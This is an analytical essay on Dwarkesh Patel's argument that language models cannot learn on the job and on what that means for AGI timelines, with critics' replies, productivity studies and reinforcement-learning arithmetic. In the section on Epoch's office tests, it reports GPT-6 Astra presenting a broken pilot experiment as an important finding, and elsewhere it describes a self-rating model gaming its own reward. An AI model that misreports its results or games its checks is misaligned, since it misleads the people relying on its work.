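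Those odds combine two numbers that are for different events and come from different times, so they aren't Patel's real odds. The 60 percent comes from his book, and he explained it on the Limitless Podcast without correcting or renewing it. It is also a forecast of AGI, which he thinks requires learning on the job, so the chance of learning on the job by 2040 must be at least as high as the chance of AGI. If that chance were 70 percent, the yearly chance would fall only from about 9 percent to about 6 percent.

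Patel's own statements in the July interview allow a somewhat fairer comparison. He thought AGI was likely within the next decade and that his own timeline was slightly longer than 2032. For the purposes of discussion, he defined AGI as AI that can do all, or perhaps 90 percent, of what people can do at a desk. If "slightly longer" meant even odds by 2034, and he still believed there was a 60 percent chance by 2040, the yearly chance of AGI would average roughly 7 percent until 2034 and just under 4 percent from then until 2040. He had said that the odds would crater, and on these assumptions they would fall by about half, although the drop around 2030 could be sharper than these multiyear averages show.

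Patel's forecasts for learning on the job are in some tension. He found it hard to see how it could happen within the next few years, and he thought AI progress would slow after 2030, yet he gave it even odds by 2032. Suppose the chance is 5 percent a year in 2026, 2027, 2031 and 2032. For the total to reach 50 percent by the end of 2032, the chance would have to be about 15 percent a year from 2028 through 2030. That is possible, but it concentrates much of the probability in a short period. Patel could answer that continual learning needs a new idea more than a thousand times the computing power, so its odds needn't fall so much when the growth in computing power ends.

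### Why he was also bullish

On the Limitless Podcast, Patel complained that people had read too much into the essay's title and not followed its arguments. He had been arguing against people who thought AGI was two years away, but he believed financial markets and the general public were greatly underestimating it.

In the essay, Patel still marveled at the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the steps these models write out before they answer. He had seen them break down a problem and change approach when they were making no progress. He had also given Claude Code a vague description and watched it build a working application in ten minutes. His best explanation was that Claude Code ran on a "baby general intelligence".

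Patel's biggest reason for optimism followed from his complaint that models can't learn on the job. If that keeps capable models from being useful employees, their value should jump once they can do it. They could also share what they learn more easily than people can. An experienced lawyer can pass on her knowledge only slowly, to a few junior colleagues. Copies of an AI start with identical weights, so Patel expected that a company could combine what all the copies had learned and give it to each of them, which would in effect let one AI learn every job in the economy at once.

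Ten thousand copies working for a year would accumulate ten thousand years of experience. Patel had described the same possibility in the May episode, and Douglas remarked that it would matter even if models were a thousand times less efficient at learning than people. The ten thousand copies would then still gain ten years' worth of human learning every year. Patel thought such an AI might quickly become superintelligent in practice without any further improvement in its algorithms, and therefore without recursive self-improvement. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

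Patel didn't explain how a company would combine the lessons, which might be difficult. One employer wants transcripts word for word and another wants them smoothed out, so a model that averaged the two would suit neither. Many employers would also object if what a copy learned in their offices were shared with their competitors' copies. These problems could make the explosion slower or less broad, though even a company that pooled only what its own copies learned could give each copy the lessons of all the others, which no human workforce can do.

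On the Limitless Podcast, Patel predicted that AGI would raise economic growth by tens of percent, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The economist Tyler Cowen expected an increase of about half a percent, and also thought that o3 was already AGI. Patel connected the two opinions, since someone who believes AGI is here and sees that the world looks much the same can reasonably conclude that AGI doesn't change very much.

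Patel expected everyone to have plenty of warning before the change. AI companies compete for money and customers, so he thought they would release a broken early version of continual learning long before anyone had one that worked as well as a person's.

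## Were the models at fault, or his way of using them?

Most people who answered the June essay agreed with Patel that language models didn't learn on the job. They disagreed about whether this explained his 5 out of 10, and about how long it would stay true. Some thought he would have got much better work from the same models if he had used them more skillfully.

### A hundred hours

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Daniel Miessler (2025) argued that a hundred hours was nowhere near enough. He said that he and most of the AI enthusiasts he knew had spent that long on AI every week or two for three years. Patel's complaint that a model forgets his preferences after each session suggested to Miessler that Patel was using a chatbot in a browser and starting over every time, which Miessler called "Level 0 of the AI skill tree". Chatbots already had memory features, and there were many other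 ways to carry material from one session to the next.

Miessler guessed wrong about some of this. The hundred hours covered only the time Patel had spent building post-production tools, and someone who rewrites system prompts and works with Claude Code is past Level 0. Miessler also said some of these tasks were now close to trivial, but he offered no transcript or clips to compare with the editors' work. Still, Patel never mentions memory features in his essay and treats written instructions as the only way a user can teach a model, so there was more he could have tried.

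In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz also called it a "Skill Issue", but he suggested remedies. He replied that if one rewritten paragraph could improve a model's suggestions for the rest of a session, Patel could save a collection of such exchanges and load it at the start of every session. To keep Claude Code from undoing an improvement because its summary had lost the reason, a programmer could write the reason in a code comment, though Mowshowitz didn't know whether that worked yet. He also proposed training a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to one purpose without changing the original weights. He guessed that about ten such tricks together would solve the problem if he had a team to work on it.

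This is a good objection because it is consistent with what Patel saw. But the rewritten paragraph showed the model both how Patel writes and what he wanted from that particular essay, while a collection of old examples shows only how he writes.

Epoch, the AI research group, later had trouble even with that part. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff gave AI models their own office work and graded it as they would a colleague's. One task was to design a graphic, given many examples of Epoch's style. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the two best models they tested, made a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. More generally, the models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. This was sixteen months after Patel's essay, with much stronger models, so giving the models a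 folder of examples would probably not have solved his problem in 2025.

Mowshowitz made a different objection about the hundred hours, that people also take a long time to train. A doctor needs years of training before being much use, and many firms hire for what someone will be able to do in year four. By Patel's account, a new employee isn't much help for three to six months, or roughly 500 to 1,000 working hours. But the employee puts in most of those hours, whereas Patel spent the hundred himself, and an assistant who improves only when the boss does the work is less worth having.

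Mowshowitz also quoted Matt Reardon, who accused Patel of assuming that the work he knows best is unusually hard to automate. Mowshowitz thought Patel's work probably was harder to automate than most, because Patel is exceptionally good at it and most office work is far more routine. If so, Patel's experience was poor evidence for his claim that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. Epoch's results give Patel some support because they involved a house style for charts, which few people would consider exceptional work.

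### Giving the model more to read

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied in 2025 that continual learning as Patel described it was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He didn't expect language models ever to learn as people do, and didn't think they needed to. He argued that with enough background material and good software for finding the relevant parts, a model with fixed weights would behave as if it had learned. He compared AI development to aviation, with engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' machine into a 737.

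Lambert pointed out that hardly anyone had given a model the material a colleague would have. All the writing in his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, by a model's estimate, and would fit in an existing model's context window, but he admitted he had never tried this. He expected better tools for managing such material in 2026, and something that felt like rapid adaptation in perhaps 2027. Without those tools, he thought, the models were hopeless at continual learning, as Patel had said.

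Lambert and Patel agreed about the products of 2025 but disagreed about whether a person's know-how can be written down. Lambert's example was formatting posts for his newsletter, with every old post tagged by topic and performance, and that record might well be enough for the task. Patel's editors had learned partly from things nobody recorded, such as what excites him in a conversation. An AI with access to every meeting would have a record of some of that, but it would still have to identify what mattered.

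### Training on his own edits

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed with Patel's date but disputed his reason for it. In a comment below Patel's essay, he gave a median of roughly 2032 for "things going crazy", and he doubted that companies could automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. However, he thought that simple fine-tuning, with a bit of reinforcement learning, would solve the problem for the podcast tasks. A model could probably run the training itself, but nobody had made this into an easy-to-use feature.

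Greenblatt didn't test the idea, but Patel had good material for it. For each episode he had an automatic transcript and his editors' corrected version, the kind of before-and-after pair used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably would have brought the transcripts much closer to what he wanted. It would have helped less with the clips, because their success depends on an audience. The weights would also have stopped changing when training ended, so they wouldn't have reflected anything Patel said later until another run.

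Greenblatt's larger claim was that reinforcement learning could work much like learning on the job. He suspected that people mostly learn at work by noticing when something has gone well or badly, either from a coworker or from the result itself, and then adjusting. In his view, models could do the same but were worse at it, because they checked their own work less reliably and needed more examples to learn the same thing. He considered both of these differences of degree.

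The check has to remain reliable when a model is trained to score well on it. Suppose a model picks clips, rates them itself and trains on the ratings. If its ratings slightly favor clips with laughter, it will soon pick little else and rate those clips highly. Sample efficiency matters because a boss rarely comments. If Patel comments on ten clips a week, a human editor can learn a good deal from those ten. A model that needed a thousand times as many comments would take about nineteen years to learn as much.

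For someone trying to run a podcast in 2025, then, a difference of degree could be as bad as a missing ability. The distinction matters more for the forecast. Patel saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models and was waiting for somebody to find one. If Greenblatt was right, companies could solve the problem by continuing to improve two quantities.

He also compared the computation involved. Greenblatt put what a human brain performs in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected that AI companies would soon carry out training runs of 10²⁷. The ratio is

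10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300.

If a model could learn as much as a person from each experience, using no more computation than a brain, one training run would give it about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Even a run of 10²⁶ operations would give it about 330. Greenblatt concluded that such a model would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. So if AI companies have human-level learners that are merely good employees, those models either still learn less than people do from each experience or use much more computation than a brain to learn from it.

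This makes Patel's 2032 milestone strange, because he expected the explosion to come from pooling what the copies learn at work. On Greenblatt's numbers, if humanlike learning takes little compute, a company wouldn't need to wait for the copies to go out and work. If it takes a lot, the explosion could be slower than Patel thought. Greenblatt expected companies to get around poor sample efficiency with brute force, such as huge numbers of practice environments, and to fully automate AI research before any model learned on the job as well as the best people. In that case, continual learning would not be a bottleneck on the way to AGI.

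The lifetime figure is rough because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a hundred or more. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, a person would reach 3 × 10²³ operations before turning ten. If the true lifetime figure were a hundred times higher, the training run would equal 33 lifetimes of computation, which might produce a very well-trained worker but not obviously a superintelligence. The run would also need enough material worth learning from to fill those lifetimes.

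Greenblatt also doubted that trouble learning was what usually held the models back. In software engineering, they couldn't match people given three hours for a task, and they typically failed because they got confused or were bad at working independently. He allowed that the podcast might be different.

### 2028 or 2032

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted most of Patel's reasoning but expected the change sooner. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. In his reply to Patel, he said that his median for an intelligence explosion had become a year later since he wrote the scenario, moving to 2028. He expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by early 2028. He thought this roughly corresponded to an AI that could do Patel's taxes, which Patel gave even odds by the end of 2028. Their only serious remaining disagreement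 was about continual learning, which Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did.

Kokotajlo argued that research would speed up once AI could program better than any person, and again once AI did all of the research. An invention that seems to belong in 2032 would then arrive later in 2028. He also expected the first version to be crude. In *AI 2027*, a company fine-tunes its model on fresh data from real work every week, then every day, until a more elegant method replaces this.

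If continual learning would otherwise take from the start of 2028 to the end of 2032, Kokotajlo's dates require five years of research progress in one. Patel doesn't really address this in his essay. He mentions AI building its own successors as a possibility, but he bases his date for continual learning on how long human researchers have taken to do things.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how large the speed-up will be. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had people spend eight hours making a fine-tuning program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is large for a change of model. But the study was a pilot with a single, easily scored task, and everyone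 had AI, so it didn't measure how much faster they were than people working without it.

METR also examined how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the case that matters most for Kokotajlo's argument.

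The public evidence is better on why faster programming might not speed up everything else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, the holdup was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. In September 2026, John Schulman made a similar point about research, telling Patel that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive. Kokotajlo could reply that AI will eventually do the reviewing too, but that is a forecast about AI's judgment, and superhuman programming doesn't guarantee good judgment.

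### Twenty percent faster or nineteen percent slower

Patel and Miessler were both reporting impressions, which a study published a month after Patel's essay suggests treating with caution. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took.

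The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting savings of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The programmers in the study knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the results to other settings or future models. The results fit Patel's explanation, since someone with five years of accumulated context has little to gain from an assistant with none, but they don't prove it. The study does show that skilled programmers, most of whom had already spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models, can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time. They overestimated how much AI helped, so the result gives no reason to think Patel was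 too harsh. It is more of a problem for Miessler, who was enthusiastic and offered only his own impressions, though he had far more practice than these programmers.

If one model had done Patel's transcripts as well as his editors did, that would have proved that models could do the work. His failure shows less, because a better prompt might have worked the next day. But Patel had technical knowledge, money and friends at Anthropic, so he was better placed than most managers. If he couldn't get satisfactory work out of the models, most companies probably couldn't either. His failure is therefore reasonable evidence about how fast businesses would adopt the AI of 2025, but much weaker evidence about what AI would be able to do in 2032.

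Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more programmers. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first study had paid $150). Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first study, and 4 percent less for new recruits. Both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the tasks programmers held back were the ones where AI helped most, but it called its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

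Self-reported gains kept climbing in the meantime. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more *valuable* their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR (2026) attributes the gap to people using AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build and isn't very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of those contacted by email responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

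Patel was less likely to make this error than the programmers, because he was judging the quality of finished transcripts and not his own speed. But nobody else graded the transcripts, and he knew which ones a model had written.

### Freelance projects, office work and a birthday party

The Remote Labor Index avoids both problems. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, including video, animation and audio work, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 percent, about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8.

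That is a sixfold rise, but the best agent still falls short on more than five projects in six. The newer models also had better supporting software, so some of the gain came from how people set them up, as Patel's critics would expect. But the failures don't fit Patel's diagnosis well. A freelancer normally works from a brief and some files, without spending six months in the client's office. When an AI does such a project badly, its inability to learn on the job is unlikely to be the main reason. Greenblatt's explanation, that the models are not yet good enough at the work, fits better.

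Epoch's office tasks are closer to what Patel asked of his tools. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so tight that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. This is a failure of self-checking, the first of the two weaknesses Greenblatt described. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and the staff had begun handing that work over. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for employees.

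Epoch, like Patel, found the work impressive but kept people on to do it. The 65 percent and Patel's 5 out of 10 can't be compared, because they are on unrelated scales.

Mowshowitz had also disputed the other half of the June essay, on computer use, arguing that taxes weren't as hard to learn as Patel feared. Patel worried about how long a model would have to work before getting a score. Mowshowitz replied that a tax return breaks down into small steps that a person or another AI can check, and that an agent able to click buttons and use menus very reliably would have most of what the job requires. He thought both of the dates to which Patel gave even odds were too late. The human standard may also be lower than it sounds, since Mowshowitz remembered paying a prestigious accounting firm that forgot to include his city tax.

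Agents improved quickly at shorter tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task in simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken about 75 minutes. But Patel's bet was about a week-long project. If 72.6 percent were the chance of finishing each task correctly, and the taxes required ten such tasks in a row, an agent would complete all ten correctly only about 4 percent of the time (0.726¹⁰ ≈ 0.04). An agent that noticed and corrected its mistakes would do much better, so Mowshowitz's point about checking each step is important.

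None of these tests includes chasing people for missing invoices. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) considered a similar task in August, when it scored its January predictions about AI. One prediction was that by the end of the year AI could organize a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, from the invitations to the food. The newsletter found this oddly hard to judge, because AI seemed able to do every part but there was no documented case of it doing the whole thing. A wedding for a hundred was still clearly out of reach, because mistakes in reliability and judgment would do too much damage in a project that size. A small business's taxes probably fall somewhere between the two in difficulty, and Patel's even-odds date for AI doing them was still two years away.

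### What the models could remember by late 2026

Long contexts and saved notes had let models get surprisingly far in games, where a player has to learn from what happens. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after months of play, and in June Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Planned Obsolescence judged that 50 hours wasn't far from what a ten-year-old would need, and that the model probably used much less computation than the child's brain. Slay the Spire, a card game that punishes bad strategy, was harder. Even with software built for the game, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Neither game is quite a test of learning from scratch, since the internet is full of advice about Pokémon.

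Patel's own production work also came to use an agent with saved preferences, if his sponsor's copy is accurate. The page for his September 2026 episode with Schulman carries an advertisement for Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the advertisement, when an editor posts a rough cut in Slack, the agent opens the transcript, finds the moments that Patel's notes refer to and suggests edits using "a file of my preferences". It then sends him its best candidates for clips. The advertisement is not evidence that the suggestions are good, but finding clips was one of the three jobs Patel had scored at 5 out of 10, and the saved file is close to what Mowshowitz and Miessler had recommended. Patel still reviews the candidates, and he still has editors.

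Patel didn't think such files would be enough for a whole job. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated his saxophone comparison and argued that experience eventually has to go "into the brain", which for a model means its weights. His view of notes had hardly changed in fourteen months, although the models reading them had improved a great deal. Lambert's prediction for 2026 was about half right so far. Better tools for supplying context existed, but Epoch's cluttered chart suggests that the models still didn't always use that context well.

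People at the AI companies disagreed about how soon the problem would be more fully solved. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had agreed with Patel that the problem was serious, while Dario Amodei had sounded more hopeful in August 2025. Start-ups were also working on it. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, whose founders want to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years does. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, so its page is better evidence of investors' interest than of a working product.

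Patel's August piece also suggests why Greenblatt's remedy might not have become an ordinary feature. A company can serve a model cheaply because thousands of customers use the same weights at once. For a model like DeepSeek V3, Patel estimated that the hardware is fully used only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at the same time. A podcaster with a private copy of all the weights might send one request at a time, and each request could then take a hundred or more times as much computing power. A large firm with thousands of busy agents could avoid most of that extra computing.

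The penalty applies only if the lessons require changing all the weights. The kind of LoRA Mowshowitz suggested is small enough that many customers can share the main model and each add their own. So whether Patel could have a cheap AI editor that learns from him depends partly on how much of a good editor's knowledge fits in a small add-on.

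## Autumn and December 2025: from a personal complaint to a general argument

In June 2025 Patel argued from his own attempts to get work out of language models. By the end of the year, the podcast tools had dropped out of his case. In two essays, published in November and December, he argued that AI companies were putting their money into a kind of training that wouldn't produce AGI soon, and that the way they were spending it suggested as much. (That autumn he had also interviewed the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, all of whom thought current models lacked something important.)

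This made his argument easier to test than when it relied on transcripts only he could grade. Anyone can check a formula, or ask why a company would pay experts to teach a model Excel.

### How much a model learns from a pass or a fail

Patel's November essay is about the efficiency of reinforcement learning, which he split into two factors:

information per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × information per attempt

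Other critics had concentrated on the number of attempts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had described that problem a month earlier in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets a correction after every token. Ord estimated that each correction carries at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later, where one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long programming tasks, before its answer is marked right or wrong, and that result carries at most one bit. Ord concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available from an hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

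Patel added that most attempts yield far less than one bit. If a model nearly always fails, one more failure is hardly news. Let *p* be the chance that the model gives the right answer. When training shows it the right answer, as pretraining does, it gains −log₂ *p* bits. When training tells it only whether its own guess was right, it gains on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

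For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the labelled answer is worth −log₂(0.001) ≈ 9.97 bits. The pass or fail is worth (0.001 × 9.97) + (0.999 × 0.00144) ≈ 0.0114 bits, or about 870 times less. Patel's formulas give these values at other pass rates:

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from the labelled answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
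| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel's example was an untrained model completing the phrase "The sky is". Pretraining gives the model the correct word, "blue", and adjusts its weights to make that word more likely. With reinforcement learning, the model might guess "halcyon", learn that it was wrong, try "serendipity", and continue through a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

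Ord's factor and Patel's multiply together. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt gets about a millionth of a bit of information per token. By Ord's estimate, late pretraining provides more than two million times as much.

Rare successes also make training erratic. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The model learns almost nothing from a batch with no successes, while a single success in a batch shifts the weights sharply toward whatever happened to work that time.

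All of this gets much better as the pass rate approaches one half. Patel thought this was why self-play had been so productive, since a player matched against an equal wins about half the time. He thought it was also why it helps to give a model easy problems before hard ones. It also explained a complaint he had given to the Skeptic in 2023, that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, since there is nothing to bring out if the model never succeeds.

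Patel then generalized his June complaint. An entrepreneur starting her second company has learned a great deal from her first, but hardly any of it from whether that company succeeded or failed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses only the result. He suspected that this was also why models that excel in programming competitions leave obvious bugs in real projects. Models try quick tricks that fit the type of problem far more often than careful general methods, and both earn the same reward if they pass.

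### What the arithmetic leaves out

Readers soon found a flaw in the comparison. In the last row of the table, where the pass rate is 90 percent, a pass or fail seems to carry three times as much information as the labelled answer. That can't be right, because anyone who sees the answer also knows whether the guess was correct. Patel got this result because his formula for the labelled answer measures the surprise of one particular answer, while his formula for reinforcement learning averages the surprise over both outcomes.

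A fair comparison uses the average information from each kind of feedback. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, seeing the right answer gives it 1.49 bits on average, and finding out whether its own guess was right gives it 0.91. With only two possible answers, the averages are equal, because ruling out one answer leaves the other.

If anything, this correction strengthens Patel's argument. It removes the range in which reinforcement learning had seemed to do better, and his figures of 10 and 0.011 bits are still right for a model guessing at random among a thousand answers.

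A more serious objection concerns his claim that models spend most of their training at very low pass rates. He assumed that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would then use four-fifths of the computation needed to get from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100 percent. But the known scaling laws describe prediction error, not pass rates, and by a common rule of thumb, going from 90 to 99 percent takes as much computation as reaching 90 percent. In any case, companies begin reinforcement learning only after pretraining has made a model fairly capable. The formula therefore helps explain why reinforcement learning can't start from nothing, but we can't use it to predict how much a strong model can improve.

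Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whose doubts Patel quoted in December, had at first accepted this kind of reasoning and was puzzled by how well reinforcement learning kept working in practice. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026), he points out that it can take a model from barely managing a task to near perfection in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, supplies far more bits but works less well.

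Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the one bit from reinforcement learning is entirely about the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any given task, so the useful part gets lost in the rest. Patel had similarly conceded in November that reinforcement learning supplies fewer bits but very valuable ones. Millidge agreed with him that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning works.

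They also agreed that the gains are uneven. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning gives up breadth for depth. He recalled that DeepMind's Atari-playing programs usually got worse at learning one game after training on another, and that the company's superhuman Go program couldn't have played tic-tac-toe against a child. So the information argument is a weak reason to expect reinforcement learning to stall on the tasks companies choose to train on, but a better reason to doubt that the gains will spread to other tasks. Patel wrote about that doubt next.

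### Why teach a model Excel?

On December 2, Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that he was confused by people who expected AGI soon and were also excited about reinforcement learning. An industry had grown up to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People, he noted, don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not near.

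He quoted Millidge, who had compared the new industry to the expert systems of an earlier era of AI, when companies paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into rules. Now companies were paying doctors and PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning. Millidge had lengthened his own timelines slightly because of how much effort this took.

Patel thought the same problem was clearest in robotics. A person with very little practice can do useful work by operating an existing robot remotely, so the hardware must be good enough. Companies still had to visit a thousand homes to collect data on folding laundry, because their software couldn't learn the way the operator does.

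His best example came from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist who had long timelines. When they asked her what AI would struggle with, she said her recent work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that."

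Patel saw this as exactly the point of disagreement. Someone could train a model to recognize macrophages on slides prepared this lab's way, but they would have to train it again for the lab's next small task, and each project would cost more than it saved. The biologist can pick up such a task from a colleague's remarks. Patel said that every job involves a hundred things a day that take judgment and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day, so nobody could automate even one job with a fixed set of skills.

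This is a stronger version of his complaint about the transcripts, because he grants that the model can learn the task and asks who will pay to teach it. But the argument depends on the cost of custom training, which could fall. If an agent could gather the slides, train a classifier and check it in an afternoon, custom training might be worthwhile even for small tasks. Ryan Greenblatt had already suggested in June that models could run their own fine-tuning.

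The either/or also leaves out the possibility that practice in many different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. The practice would then be neither pointless nor a sign that AGI is far off. Dario Amodei gave roughly this answer in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026). He recalled that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of mostly literary text, didn't generalize well. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei said Anthropic likewise built its environments to get models to generalize, and wasn't trying to cover every skill.

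Patel asked why anyone would bother with reinforcement learning if models could already learn so quickly from their context. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered that reinforcement learning clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't yet. He also asked what would happen to anything a model learned on the job when the model was reset every two months.

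Amodei's comparison describes how broad practice could lead to general learning, but it doesn't prove that it does. A good test would be whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. Ord's Atari example is a reason for doubt, although those programs started with none of a language model's general knowledge.

It may also be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel anticipated this reply and accepted it for browsers and terminals, but answered that people underrate how much of most jobs is particular to one company. He is probably right about jobs, but his concession makes the companies' spending weaker evidence of what they expected. Employers know that almost any new hire could learn Excel, and they still prefer one who already has. A company that expected humanlike learners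 in 2029 would also want something to sell in 2026. The spending on environments is good evidence that AI companies didn't expect models to learn on the job within a year or so, but weak evidence about what they expected within five years.

### The automated researcher

People who expected AGI within five years also replied that AI companies don't need to teach a model every job if they can teach it AI research. Millions of copies of that automated researcher could then work out how to make models learn efficiently from experience.

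This reminded Patel of the old joke about the business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that the automated researcher would find the algorithm for AGI, which people had been looking for without success for most of a century, "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have".

If Patel was right about this step, human researchers would have to solve continual learning themselves, at roughly their usual pace, and a timeline of ten or twenty years would be reasonable. If he was wrong, models that were still bad at learning on the job might be good enough at research to fix the problem, in which case it would hardly delay AGI.

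There is no general reason to believe that a system can't invent an ability it doesn't have, which is the objection taken literally. The programmers who built the first chess computer to beat a world champion could not have beaten him. For centuries, toolmakers have used crude machines to make more precise ones.

But a better version of the argument follows from what Patel wrote in June, though he didn't spell it out. Research is also a job people learn by doing. A good researcher remembers what failed months ago and gradually develops a sense of which ideas deserve a month of work. An AI that can't accumulate experience might be a mediocre researcher for the same reason it was a mediocre podcast editor.

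How serious this is depends on how easily someone can check the work. The quality of a clip is a matter of taste, but a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction error. A system that tries thousands of methods and keeps records might therefore find good ones without its judgment improving. That approach works less well when a single experiment takes weeks on thousands of chips, or when it is hard to decide what to measure. The century of failure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of that time researchers had almost no computing power by today's standards.

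Patel also argued that the companies themselves didn't seem to believe in this plan. A model doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides to do the work of a researcher like Ilya Sutskever, so he reasoned that companies teaching such skills must expect models to keep generalizing poorly. This has the same weakness as his argument about Excel, because a company can work on automated research and sell office skills to pay for it. Patel abandoned this argument entirely in November 2026, when he argued that narrow progress in AI research would lead to general abilities, even though GPT-6 "can't be my video editor."

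### The missing trillions

Patel also returned to his July comparison between AI revenue and wages. He argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on tokens if models could really do knowledge work. He wrote that actual revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or ten thousand times too small.

That is somewhat exaggerated. In the February interview, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had risen from $1 billion to $9 or $10 billion in 2025, and Patel put the wages people earn at more than $50 trillion, about 5,000 times as much. Adding the roughly $10 billion Patel had cited for OpenAI in July lowers the ratio to about 2,500.

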